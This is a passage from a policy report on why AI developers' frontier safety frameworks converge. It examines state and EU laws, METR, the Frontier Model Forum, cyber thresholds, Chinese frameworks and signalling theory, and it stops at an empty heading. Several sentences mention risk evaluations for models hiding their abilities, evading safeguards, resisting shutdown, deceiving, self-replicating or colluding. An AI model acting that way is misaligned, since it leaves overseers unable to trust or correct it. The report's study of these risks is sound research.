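The laws do more than copy the companies, though. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Anthropic's proposal included neither this duty nor the measures to secure models that all the other instruments in the CSIS comparison have. The Code's requirement for outside evaluation went further than any company's framework at the time, and industry objected that it exceeded the AI Act. Illinois ultimately kept its audit requirement. Legislators seem able to add to industry practice when the addition costs little or when a government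 has other leverage, as the EU does through its market.

The companies also disagreed about regulation, so the law could not simply follow their wishes. Anthropic supported SB 53, Meta fought two state bills and refused to sign the Code, and xAI took no public position on SB 53 and then cited it in the opening lines of its framework. OpenAI's June proposal would write SB 53, RAISE and Illinois' SB 315 into federal law, according to an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group. Of the three, only SB 315 requires audits, though OpenAI may support the package without supporting every clause.

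### Who moved first

CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which companies, legislators and experts influenced one another from the autumn of 2023, and rejects the idea that the EU simply exported its rules. It names President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first influential document on frontier AI governance. That is right for the computing threshold that many later rules use, but Anthropic published its safety framework about six weeks before the order.

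Before the Bletchley summit, the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies on a list of topics, one of which was "responsible capability scaling". The request came after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and before OpenAI's first framework. So government interest may have influenced OpenAI, even though no government had yet asked for a framework in the form the Seoul commitments later described. The order of events differs from one feature to another:

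| Feature | Early company version | Government version | Who was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published framework with capability thresholds | Anthropic, September 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies |
| A promise to halt if safeguards fall short | Anthropic, September 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024; later dropped from RAISE | Companies |
| Manipulation as a severe risk | OpenAI, December 2023 | EU Code, July 2025 | Companies, though OpenAI had dropped it by then |
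| Catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | xAI, December 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 | Government |
| Compulsory testing by outsiders | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 | EU Code, July 2025 | Government |

Dates can rule out a direction of influence more easily than they can prove one. SB 53 can't have caused Anthropic's thresholds of 2023. But Anthropic's early policy doesn't by itself show that legislators needed a company to give them the idea, because METR had introduced it first. METR has also helped carry the form from governments back to companies. In the summer of 2025, METR (2025) released an example framework for developers to adapt, based mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on its own summary of common elements in companies' policies. A company that used it would be following a regulator whose rules had drawn on companies' earlier policies,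 so influence would have run in both directions.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

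The accord's promise on outside evaluators is looser than the one Anthropic and OpenAI made seventeen days earlier, and it contains none of the duties that make Illinois' law enforceable. Like the Seoul commitments, the accord spread a leading company's idea to others, and the government accepted less than the company had offered.

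## What part did shared advisers and the industry association play?

Shared advisers worked out the basic structure of a safety framework before most companies had written one, and members of the industry association follow that structure much more closely than other Western developers do. Normative pressure, the influence of shared professional networks, would produce roughly this result. But the association admits only developers that can already build frontier models and review them for safety, so its members might have written similar frameworks without it.

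### METR's proposal

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out a week after Anthropic's policy took effect, too late for Anthropic to have copied its form. But METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about such policies, and its footnote cites statements by Anthropic, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary. Companies and officials seem to have been discussing the idea with the same advisers at about the same time. If so, Anthropic's policy and the British government's request for "responsible capability scaling" may have had a common source, without either prompting the other.

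METR designed its proposal to suit people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. People who wanted a moratorium on AI development could support it because a company would have to stop once tests found a dangerous ability it couldn't contain, and people who thought it too early to worry could support it because the company could carry on until then. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations with disputed goals to borrow an answer rather than settle the argument, and METR offered them one to borrow.

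METR also hoped that the form would spread. It thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would then compare the policies, and that regulators could later use the companies' experience and hire people who had it. OpenAI published its framework less than three months later. METR expected outsiders to seek higher standards than the companies had set for themselves, but American legislators have so far not written the companies' most demanding promise into law.

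Companies that wrote frameworks later could work from METR's 2024 summary. METR now also offers example drafts, which it calls illustrative, and invites developers working on a framework to get in touch. One draft is for "pre-frontier" AI, and METR's guidance in 2023 already covered much simpler policies for developers that were not pushing the frontier. So a short framework like Cohere's doesn't show that a company lacked or ignored METR's advice, because METR might well have advised such a company to write less.

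### The British institute and SaferAI

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists three organisations that had analysed the frameworks' common elements without scoring them: METR, the Frontier Model Forum and the UK AI Security Institute, listed under its earlier name, AI Safety Institute. The institute is a government body, so its advice carries some official weight as well as expertise.

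These advisers also relied on one another. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that companies increasingly agreed on the structure of frameworks but still differed in how they carried them out. It cited METR, its own earlier brief and *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknell and Masterson of the British institute. Three organisations describing the same few policies will naturally find much the same structure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the structure is right.

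SaferAI, which draws on older high-risk industries, helped write G42's framework. Of the companies that published frameworks, only G42 had a formal management committee for risk. The committee may have come from SaferAI's advice, though G42 could already have had it.

### How the Forum decides what is good practice

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund it through fees, their representatives oversee it, and it does not lobby. It is small, with revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025 (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, 2025). Most of its six board members hold policy or governance posts at their own companies. For example, Michael Sellitto is Anthropic's head of global affairs, and Natasha Crampton is Microsoft's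 chief responsible AI officer.

The Frontier Model Forum's recommendations come largely from its members' staff. For *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in July 2024, the Forum interviewed safety experts from member firms and held workshops with them, adding outside researchers' views "where possible". It admitted there was little scientific consensus on how to test AI for safety. The "best practices" were therefore those that experts at the leading companies had begun to agree on, and they may not be the ones that work best.

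One of these practices was to consider a model's marginal risk, meaning how much more dangerous information it can supply than an ordinary web search. OpenAI's first framework had already made a similar comparison, so here the Forum was passing on something at least one member did.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* came out in November 2024, three months before the Paris deadline. The Forum drew it from the Seoul commitments, members' published frameworks and expert input, and called the result a "preliminary consensus among member firms". Microsoft, a founding member, had not yet published a framework. The brief could have shaped the frameworks that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon published in February 2025, whereas most of the Forum's later work came too late to do so.

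The Forum's footnotes credit METR with early thinking on the subject, and the two plans are close:

| Subject | METR's proposal, September 2023 | The Forum's brief, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger line | Findings about a model's abilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Thresholds for capability or risk, with the reasons for choosing them |
| Tests | Procedures that catch early warning signs promptly | How and when the company will assess its models |
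| Protection | The measures needed to contain catastrophic risk | Planned measures at each threshold |
| Halting | Readiness to pause capability improvements until protection catches up | "Appropriate action", such as restricting development and public deployment |
| Accountability | Ways for outsiders to check and criticise how the company keeps its policy | Internal and external oversight, "as appropriate" |

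The main differences are in the last two rows, where the Forum's version is softer. In METR's example of a model that could help make biological weapons, a developer that couldn't prevent misuse could not deploy the model, even internally. The Forum mentioned only public deployment. It also summarised the commitment as a pause in development "or" deployment, so pausing either one would be enough. By METR's count, Amazon is the only Forum member that lacks any of the nine elements. It has no condition for halting development, but its condition for halting deployment is enough to meet the Forum's summary.

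In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum began a series of longer technical reports, which now cover capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* dates the first to 22 April 2025, after all ten Western companies had published their frameworks. The reports could therefore have influenced only later revisions, such as Microsoft's in 2026, which cites the report on thresholds.

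The Forum launched the series by claiming that twelve published frameworks showed a growing consensus. It argued that more uniform practice would set clearer expectations and let outsiders compare companies. Although the companies agreed that they should publish a framework, they had not agreed on what it should contain. By METR's count, three of the twelve (Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver) had no capability thresholds, the feature that most distinguishes these documents from ordinary safety policies.

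### Members and non-members

If shared advice and membership made the frameworks alike, Forum members' frameworks should resemble one another more closely than non-members' do. As a simple test, the table uses METR's December 2025 list to count how many companies in each group have each element.

| Element | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA, xAI |
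|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Security for model weights | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Deployment safeguards | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Condition for halting deployment | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Condition for halting development | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Full elicitation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Timetable for evaluations | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
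| Accountability | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Plan for updates | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Total | 27 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 22 of 36 |

The six members have 53 of a possible 54 elements, or 98%, and the four Western non-members have 22 of 36, or 61%. METR based its list on the first three, but the other three members still have 96%.

Among the later seven, the three members have the three highest counts. If membership had nothing to do with the counts, the chance of that would be 1 in 35. The whole gap comes from the five elements specific to frontier safety, where the three members have 14 of a possible 15 and the four non-members have 6 of a possible 20.

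Full elicitation is the most informative row, because all six members have it and no Western non-member does. The Seoul commitments didn't call for it, so a company that only wanted to satisfy the governments could have left it out. Non-members could have found the idea in METR's public summary, so something else set members apart, perhaps regular contact with people who ran such tests, or models strong enough to make the problem pressing.

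Another pattern is harder to attribute to the Forum. Five of its six members treat automated AI research as a risk in its own right, but only one of the four non-members, Magic, does. Yet the Forum's 2024 brief named only weapons and cyberattacks as risks that frameworks should cover, and stated that there was no broad consensus on others. Members probably got the idea elsewhere, perhaps from the first three frameworks, METR or their own work.

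### Who gets to be a member

Members and non-members already differed in ways that could produce the same gap. According to its *Membership* page, which named the six members in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum requires evidence that a company can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The company must also publicly disclose guidelines for evaluating and reducing risk, and have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. A company that meets these conditions already has much of a framework, including something close to a condition for halting deployment. The Forum may therefore have admitted companies that were already alike, rather than making them alike.

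Selection probably doesn't explain everything, because the members have both full elicitation and a timetable for evaluations, and the membership criteria mention neither. But a company with stronger models has more reason to test them thoroughly, and most of the members are very large companies with the staff to write a complete policy.

xAI is the best check on that explanation. The computing estimates that CSIS used put it at the frontier, yet it has only six elements. NVIDIA is hardly short of money and has five, though it mainly sells chips. These two cases suggest that size and model strength don't produce a full framework by themselves. They can't show that membership does, because xAI differs from the members in many other ways, including how its owner runs it.

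G42 has all nine elements without belonging to the Forum, so membership isn't necessary for a complete framework. But SaferAI helped G42, so this case still fits the broader idea that shared experts spread the plan. Naver, the other non-Western publisher, is also outside the Forum and has five of the nine elements.

### Knowledge or conformity?

Expert networks can make companies alike by teaching them something useful or by teaching them what others expect. Some of what the Forum shares is clearly useful. Its AI Safety Fund, supported by the founding companies and philanthropists, helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 expert-checked questions on practical problems in virus research. The research group SecureBio built the test, which companies, regulators and academics can all use. Companies that adopt the same good test will become more alike, but they will also learn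 something about their models.

In March 2025 the members also signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats against them and worrying capabilities. This information could help a company write better thresholds, but the agreement came a month too late to affect the first frameworks of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Other Forum work comes closer to an agreement on how companies should behave. That same month, the Forum proposed sorting biological test results into three tiers: those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts, and those to keep private. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed report could help an attacker build a biological weapon. A shared rule also protects each company from criticism for disclosing less than it could, because its competitors disclose no more.

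Governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, is the clearest sign that companies took only some of the advice. SaferAI found its largest gap here, with a median score of 20%, while a company that combined its peers' best practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Banks and nuclear operators have long used such arrangements, so unsolved problems in AI science don't explain the low scores. The AI researchers and policy staff who wrote the frameworks may not have known these practices well, but METR had asked for accountability from the start, and managers have an obvious reason not to appoint someone who can overrule them.

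Expert networks therefore probably spread both knowledge and conformity. Advisers supplied the outline and some of the methods. Companies more readily adopted the parts their own researchers could use than the parts that would give outsiders or auditors power over a decision.

### A new standards body

Some of the Forum's members now want a stronger organisation. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokerage firms. Stan's *Google,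 OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers are undecided.

The Forum describes practices that its members are free to adopt or ignore. An authority that certifies auditors could make a common standard much harder to refuse, and that pressure would be coercive even though no government applied it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies behind the plan for such an authority, also published the first frameworks. Their original plan included federal oversight, but a draft White House order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang opposed new regulation (李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, citing The Information). Meta is a Forum member but is not expected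 to be in the first round of assessments.

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, has argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set everyone else's rules, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, since Cohere's framework departs furthest from the common plan and would need the most rewriting to match it. But his worry resembles what Oliver called manipulation, in which an organization changes the demand itself.

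The people involved overlap too. METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content of its 2023 proposal. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the American government's AI testing centre. 李 names him and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, among the possible scientific advisers to the new authority, though the working group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. If both accepted, people who helped design the voluntary frameworks in 2023 would advise the body that sets the industry's standards.

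## Do the companies share an understanding of the risks?

Developers may also have arrived at similar frameworks because they face the same danger and reason about it in the same way (functional convergence). The evidence for this is good for the frameworks' general outline and for the two or three most familiar risks, but much weaker for the details. Few companies explain their choices, none says precisely how much risk it would accept, and they set different danger thresholds for the same risk.

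### The case for a common answer

A developer in 2024 that had never seen another company's policy could still have decided in advance which test results would call for which safeguards. It couldn't predict exactly what its next model would be able to do, and some of the possible harms were irreversible. Aviation and nuclear power built up their safety practices by learning from accidents, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, but nobody can plan to learn from the first AI-assisted pandemic. Full protection for every model would waste money on models that turned out to be harmless, and protection after a disaster would come too late. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) defends such "if-then" rules as a way to avoid both premature spending and delay.

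Similar reasoning shortens the list of risks. According to the Forum, frameworks are most useful for risks with four features:

- the model adds to the danger from tools that people already have
- the harm could be severe and on a large scale
- there is a credible path to that harm
- the harm could be immediate or impossible to reverse

A model that guides a novice through making a pathogen has all four. A model that discriminates in hiring can also do serious harm, but people have time to notice and correct the problem, so a careful company might well address it in a different policy.

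Companies also had similar evidence. METR cites assessments of biological risk by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the research institute RAND. OpenAI found that two of its models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. It later judged that deep research, its tool for researching and writing long reports, was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" do the same before safeguards were applied. Rivals were building models in much the same way, so they had reason to expect similar results.

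Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts in 2023, and SaferAI notes that many of the practices behind its own criteria had broad support in that survey. At most two companies had published frameworks by then, so the experts could hardly have been endorsing an industry custom. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) found "strong industry-wide consensus" that helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons belongs at the highest level of risk, but also found that the frameworks lacked specific, verifiable ways to measure whether a model would give such help.

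### Who gives reasons?

A company that had worked out its own list of risks should be able to explain its choices. SaferAI found that nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four areas of risk, and that most don't explain why they prioritised some and excluded others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying what they left out. The scoring may be a little harsh, because Cohere gave a reason for its exclusions and still scored 10% or less.

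OpenAI and Meta better justify the risks they include, because both publish their criteria. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Meta requires that the outcome be plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Both sets of criteria closely match the Forum's four features.

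Meta's and OpenAI's criteria may be too similar for companies that worked separately. SaferAI summarises both companies' criteria in a single list, which includes "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". The Forum was already quoting "net new" from Meta's first framework, which came out two months before OpenAI's revision. OpenAI may have taken the phrase from Meta, or both may have picked it up in the Forum.

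Similar criteria also don't produce the same list of risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in the same revision that introduced its criteria. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. SaferAI notes that OpenAI and Meta don't explain why the risks they exclude fail their criteria, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI thought mass manipulation was implausible, hard to measure or reversible.

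Meta also gave a shorter public explanation, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), when it launched its first framework. It wrote that by prioritising cyber, chemical and biological risks it could "protect national security while promoting innovation". That sounds more like an argument for officials in Washington than a conclusion from test results.

A company that derived its list of risks from its own analysis would also expect the list to be incomplete. In its first framework, OpenAI set up a workstream to look for new kinds of risk and called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive". SaferAI found no comparable commitment in the current version. Meta is a partial exception among the twelve, since it plans periodic workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes.

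### How much harm is too much?

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept, ideally stated as an amount of harm together with its probability. SaferAI scored all twelve companies on defining one, and the highest scores were Meta's 22%, OpenAI's 16% and xAI's 13%. No company combined severity with probability, and none described a process for deciding what it would tolerate.

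The companies that put numbers on severe harm chose very different ones. OpenAI's definition requires thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage of at least a few hundred billion dollars. xAI's August 2025 framework set the threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people and did little other damage would meet xAI's definition but probably not OpenAI's. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase.

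The figures the companies originally chose themselves differed at least tenfold on deaths and a hundredfold on money, which is hard to reconcile with a shared judgement about what counts as a catastrophe. Both have since quoted California's figures to comply with its law.

The low scores have innocent explanations too. SaferAI describes its criteria as aspirational and suggests that good methods for setting tolerances may not exist yet. Company lawyers would presumably object to publishing an acceptable number of deaths. So the companies might agree privately about tolerable risk, but their frameworks provide no evidence that they do.

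### How would the harm happen?

Only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios. One outcome in Meta's current framework is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software, causing mass casualties or significant financial loss. In the scenario that leads to it, a model finds, at much lower cost, flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Meta lists the abilities a model would need and tests for them.

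xAI describes five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon with a model's help and identifies the critical ones. SaferAI considers this the best published example. On threat modelling in general, it gave Meta 41% and xAI 31%, while the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor Google DeepMind, which had the longest to think about the problem, published anything as specific.

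Secrecy explains some of this. Meta leaves out the individual steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance openness and security. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modelling as a joint effort by developers, independent researchers and outside specialists. The companies' unpublished scenarios may therefore be more alike than their frameworks suggest, but that would be partly because the companies share experts.

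Meta also acknowledges "quite considerable divergence in expert opinion" about how AI abilities will develop and when. At the Seoul summit, the chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, quoted an international scientific report that called the future of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain". If the evidence left experts this divided, it is unlikely to have led a dozen companies to write similar frameworks by itself. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to imitate one another most under this kind of uncertainty.

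### Four danger lines for cyberattack

All ten Western companies cover cyberattack in some form, so their cyberattack thresholds are a fair test of whether they agree on what counts as dangerous. The table uses the thresholds reproduced by METR, except Meta's, which comes from its 2026 framework.

| Company | Who is using the model | What the model can do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Not specified | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | The existing obstacles to attacking at scale |
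| Amazon | A moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate knowledge of hacking | Enables that person to find new, valuable flaws and automate their exploitation | Public research and existing tools |
| Magic | An expert, or a talented student with three months and $1 million of computing | Cuts the expert's costs at least tenfold, or gives the student a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure | The cost without the model |
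| Meta ("High") | Attackers of high or low skill | Contributes substantially to an attack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss | The cost and time without frontier AI |

OpenAI judges a model by what it can do, whoever is using it, while Meta also requires a path to a disaster. Suppose a model automatically found and exploited flaws in popular software that a human team would need a week to find. It could reach OpenAI's High threshold, but it wouldn't fit Meta's scenario for software flaws, which starts at a month of expert work. A model that made experts five times cheaper to employ would fall short of Magic's tenfold threshold, and Amazon's threshold doesn't mention experts.

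Anthropic had no cyber threshold in 2025. In a passage METR quotes, the company said this was partly because cyber abilities might also help defenders, which could make a stricter standard unnecessary. Anthropic was unsure whether these abilities called for extra protection at all, which is a larger disagreement than one about where to set the threshold.

Companies also differ over how early to act on automated AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's lower threshold in 2025 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Amazon waits for a model that replaces human researchers and automates the whole process of building dangerous models. A company using either of the other two thresholds would probably have strengthened its safeguards long before then.

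Microsoft and Anthropic also use different baselines, as the last column of the table shows. Microsoft compares a model with the tools available now, including models that anyone can download, while Anthropic uses a baseline fixed in 2023 when it judges a model before safeguards. If the baseline moves, ten models in a row could each add a little danger without any of them crossing a threshold, even if the tenth were far more dangerous than anything available before the first. The Forum calls this "risk creep". It also warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while others go ahead, and it describes the choice as an open question.

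A defender of functional convergence could reply that we should expect differences between companies with different products and an immature science. That is reasonable, and it fits Magic, which built coding models and wrote detailed cyber thresholds. But it means the shared problem explains little about where companies set their thresholds, though it does explain why they have them.

### A check from China

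Chinese developers answer to different regulators and don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which makes them a useful comparison. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI released a framework for developers to adopt. Its "yellow lines" give early warning and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory tested for seven risks: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Western frameworks include nearly all of these, though no company covers them all.

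Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China and the West reached similar conclusions independently. Some evidence supports this. A Chinese standards committee listed weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks of AI in its safety guidance, first released in September 2024. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But the paper also recommends that China adopt frameworks of this kind, and independent agreement would strengthen that recommendation.

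The Shanghai framework shows signs of borrowing. Zhang and colleagues report that it recommends two existing biology tests, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Anthropic had used LAB-Bench on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That November, a Chinese government-affiliated institute referred to European, British and company frameworks in its report on AI security. Chinese and Western researchers had also had plenty of contact. In July 2024, a year before the Shanghai framework, Concordia AI hosted a forum that included the Shanghai laboratory's director and Yoshua Bengio, who had commented on the Seoul commitments two months earlier.

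Chinese regulators listed very different risks when they wrote rules for everyday AI services. The 2023 rules require models to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid discrimination, and a 2025 standard covers 31 kinds of risk, mostly about content, fairness, individual rights and reliability. The familiar catastrophic risks appear in non-binding guidance and in the Shanghai framework, both of which were closer to the international discussion.

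The behaviour of Chinese companies is probably more informative than either list. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, promised to test their models before release and throughout their use. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack but kept the results private. SaferAI lists both DeepSeek and Alibaba as having no published framework. So DeepSeek seems to have worried about some of the same dangers as its Western rivals without publishing the same kind of document, though it may have thresholds that it hasn't published. Recognising a risk evidently doesn't lead every company to publish an if-then policy, and the expectations of the surrounding field are a plausible reason for the difference.

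### Did the texts follow the evidence?

Tests of models' biological and cyber abilities gave more worrying results in 2025 and 2026. That needn't have led to new thresholds, because the point of writing a threshold in advance is to keep it fixed as models approach it. New evidence should instead lead companies to add risks they had missed and make vague definitions more exact.

OpenAI's revision of April 2025 partly fits this explanation. The company said AI was becoming "increasingly agentic", meaning able to act on its own, and would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI began studying whether models could hide their abilities, evade safeguards or prevent a shutdown, which is sensible for a company whose models can do more by themselves.

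Meta's changes in April 2026 are harder to interpret. Meta now applies its critical threshold even to a model that wouldn't "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, if further development could "substantially contribute" to one. Its cyber scenarios used to involve breaking into systems with the best available protection, but now the systems need only have protection typical of their kind. Both changes widen what counts as dangerous, which is reasonable when models are getting better at hacking. But California's law covers models that "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, so legal considerations may have shaped the new wording as much as test results did.

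Google DeepMind's text became less exact in September 2025. SaferAI compared the old and new versions:

- For AI research, the threshold had been progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version removed the figure and the dates.
- For cyberattack, one general definition replaced two separate thresholds with numerical benchmarks.
- For weapons, a reference to "uplift in reference scenarios" replaced specific abilities.

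SaferAI acknowledges that a company may loosen a definition because it has learned that the original was badly calibrated. Unless the company explains the change, outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason.

xAI's case looks worse. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework in August left those thresholds out, according to SaferAI. The evidence had changed, but the company removed the line that its model had crossed. xAI may have decided that the original tests were poor measures of danger, which would be a legitimate reason, but the authors found no clear justification for the weakening of its commitments.

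The timing of framework updates does little to show whether companies were responding to evidence or to regulation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists new texts from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all issued between 15 April and 22 September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic issued theirs before the EU published its Code in July, and the other three issued theirs in July or later.

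OpenAI's tighter controls on Astra are the best example of new evidence changing a company's plans. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the model's test results, the Hugging Face attack and rapid progress in the company's internal research had together made safeguards during training more urgent. Any developer that took such results seriously would want those safeguards, whatever its rivals had written. But one of OpenAI's reasons was an attack that had already happened, and the if-then rule was supposed to let companies act before one did.

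## Do companies act on their frameworks, or are they mainly signals?

Companies have mostly kept the promise to add safeguards before releasing a model they judge dangerous. They have been less reliable about publishing test results, and the promise to halt development went almost untested until the summer of 2026. This record helps test signalling, the last of the five explanations for why the frameworks look alike. If companies wrote them mainly to look responsible, we would expect them to keep the easy promises and drop the hard ones when a product is at stake.

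### What makes a signal costly

The economist Michael Spence set out signaling theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see how much education an applicant has, but not how productive the applicant will be. In a simple example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive one is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5.

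Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker would spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he doesn't study. The more productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, so she studies. Education then sorts the two correctly even if it teaches them nothing. If employers asked for less than one unit, both workers would get it, and employers would learn nothing from it.

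A safety policy is no evidence of a company's intentions if a careless company could copy it without giving anything up. Economists call such a message "cheap talk".

A promise to halt development can be very expensive to keep, but it requires nothing of a company until a model reaches the threshold in its framework. The company can hope that this never happens, or plan to drop the promise if it does. The framework's text is therefore weak evidence of sincerity unless breaking the promise has consequences, such as public embarrassment or, since January 2026, a fine in California. The company's actions once a model reaches the threshold are much better evidence.

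Halting development is probably the most expensive promise, since rivals would keep building. Delaying a release costs revenue. An outside audit can expose faults and takes some control away from managers. Listing risks or promising to update the policy costs very little. Security for model weights is expensive, but companies would pay for much of it anyway to stop rivals from stealing their product, so it is weak evidence of concern for the public.

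Companies often word their more demanding promises loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing. In 2025 Anthropic promised an outside review roughly every year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security but did not commit to an audit of whether it followed its framework.

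### Who is the audience?

Regulators, customers, staff and investors all read these policies, and they want different things. Regulators look for signs that a company can control its own risks. Customers want a dependable product, and Anthropic reassured them in 2023 that its policy would "not alter current uses of Claude" (quoted in Yew and Judge, *Anti-Regulatory AI*, 2025). Staff matter because AI researchers are scarce and some of them worry about catastrophe. SaferAI cites research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators.

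Investors may not want the firm safety commitments that regulators want. In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety promises that cut into returns, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A promise to halt "as appropriate" can satisfy an official without worrying investors the way a firm promise could, which may be one reason the wording is so common.

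### Bold promises from companies with less at stake

If companies promise more readily when they don't expect to have to keep their promises, some of the boldest promises should come from outside the leading group. SaferAI's researchers scored companies on 65 criteria, and on 16 of them the top scorer was a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the five with the most capable models at the time. For example, G42 promised annual outside audits of its compliance and scored 90% on that criterion, against 75% for Anthropic.

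The researchers offer two interpretations. The leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or companies behind the frontier may find ambitious commitments easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

The second reading fits Spence's theory, but the evidence for it is thin. Seven of the twelve companies are outside the leading five, yet they hold only a quarter of the top scores, so they are not generally outdoing the leaders. They also include Microsoft and Amazon, which are not small. Someone would have to check whether G42's audits took place.

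### Promises that companies seem to have broken

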